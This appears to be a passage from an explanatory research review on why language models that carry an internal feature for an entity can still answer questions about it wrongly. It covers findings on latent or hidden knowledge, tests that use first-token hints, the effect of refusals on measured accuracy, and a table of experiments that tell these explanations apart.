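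Smaller models lack many more facts. Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters, compared with 23% at 27 billion. Much feature-finding research uses open models in this size range, where a wrong answer is more likely than in larger models to mean that the model never learned the fact.

In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's wording and more natural ones. GPT-5 did recall fewer stored facts when the question was reversed (74%, compared with 82.9% in the original direction), but on multiple-choice questions the reverse direction was generally no harder for models. Changing an entity's name can also affect the answer, as in the "Jack Back" example, so a changed name is a more likely cause of a missed answer than ordinary rephrasing.

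Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in the activations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, records' labels and books' authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They define knowledge of an answer as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

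The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability of writing an answer or of judging it true, or from a linear classifier trained on the model's activations. If the classifier gives a higher $K$ than any of the output scores, the model has hidden knowledge by the paper's definition. The classifier's $K$ was higher by a relative 40% on average, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For example, Gemma was asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name it could confuse with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, but the classifier ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four incorrect ones. A random ranking of the six answers would do that one time in 15, so this example alone is weak evidence.

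For about 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Luck could explain this when the model gave only a few different wrong answers, but is a very unlikely explanation when it gave dozens. Gekhman and colleagues don't break down their main results by popularity, so readers can't tell from them whether hidden knowledge is more common for obscure entities.

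A third approach is to give the model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens across 16 open models.

But a hint also gives away information. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with an incorrect one of the same answer type and about the same probability under the model. They used questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A model that had stored a fifth to a third of these facts and was at chance on the rest would give about these results,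 but weaker storage of more facts could give the same results.

Further training can bring out some facts of this kind. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model trained to match biological terms to their database identifiers. The model rarely learned to produce pairs that were missing from this training. Most of those it did learn were among the 40 for which it had already shown some latent knowledge, and it learned hardly any of the other 338.

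### Models that decline to answer

Some models fail at step 4 because they decline. PopQA's marking counts "I don't know" as wrong, so if a model would get a share $c$ of questions right but declines a share $r$ of those, its measured accuracy is

$$A = c\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a model could correctly answer 90% of questions about famous entities and 50% about obscure ones, but declines to answer 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its accuracy is then about 86% for famous entities and 30% for obscure ones, so declining widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 56. Because of these declined answers, the model could appear to know nothing about an obscure entity even though it has a feature for it.

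Refusals matter more for some models than for others. A small chat version of Gemma refused almost every question about basketball players, so Ferrando and colleagues had to drop players from one analysis. Brzezinka found only two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 answers about real and invented athletes. Calderon and colleagues left non-answers, which made up less than 5% of replies, out of their calculations, so refusals cannot explain the recall failures they report.

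### Separating the explanations

When a search finds a feature for Jantsch but the model gets her instrument wrong, at least four explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | Remove the unknown-entity direction and ask again | Correct answers appear more often than for invented people |
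| Recall fails on this question | Supply the original text up to the answer, or allow thinking | The model says "tuba" |
| The model never learned this fact | Supply the same text, and ask about her other attributes | It still misses the tuba but gets other facts right |
| The feature tracks only her name | Describe her without naming her, and ask about many attributes | The feature stays silent, and the answers are no better than guesses |

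The passage test separates the second and third explanations best, but it needs a control because the passage may hint at the answer, for example by mentioning an orchestra's brass section. Researchers could repeat the test with an invented name in place of Jantsch's. If the model still outputs "tuba", the passage alone is enough to produce the answer. In the last test, a feature that fires on a description of Jantsch represents more than the spelling of her name. If it doesn't fire, that is weaker evidence that it represents only the spelling, since the model may not have learned enough about her to link her to the description.

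The explanations can also occur together. The unknown-entity direction both promotes refusal and reduces attention to the name, so removing it could improve recall as well as make the model willing to answer. Researchers should therefore try the passage with and without the direction in place. If the passage brings out the answer even with the direction in place, the model had stored the fact.

Failing all of these tests for one fact would not show that the model can answer nothing about Jantsch. Gemini-3-Pro could recall about 60% of facts from the least viewed pages. If its recall of each of the five facts tested about an entity were independent, it would miss all five only 1% of the time ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$). Recall of facts about the same entity is probably correlated, so the true figure is likely to be higher. Still, few entities with a Wikipedia page should have a feature but no correct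 answers, at least in the strongest models. Such entities are more likely in small models and among names that appear often in lists. A passing entity cell with two missed answers is also hardest to interpret in these cases.
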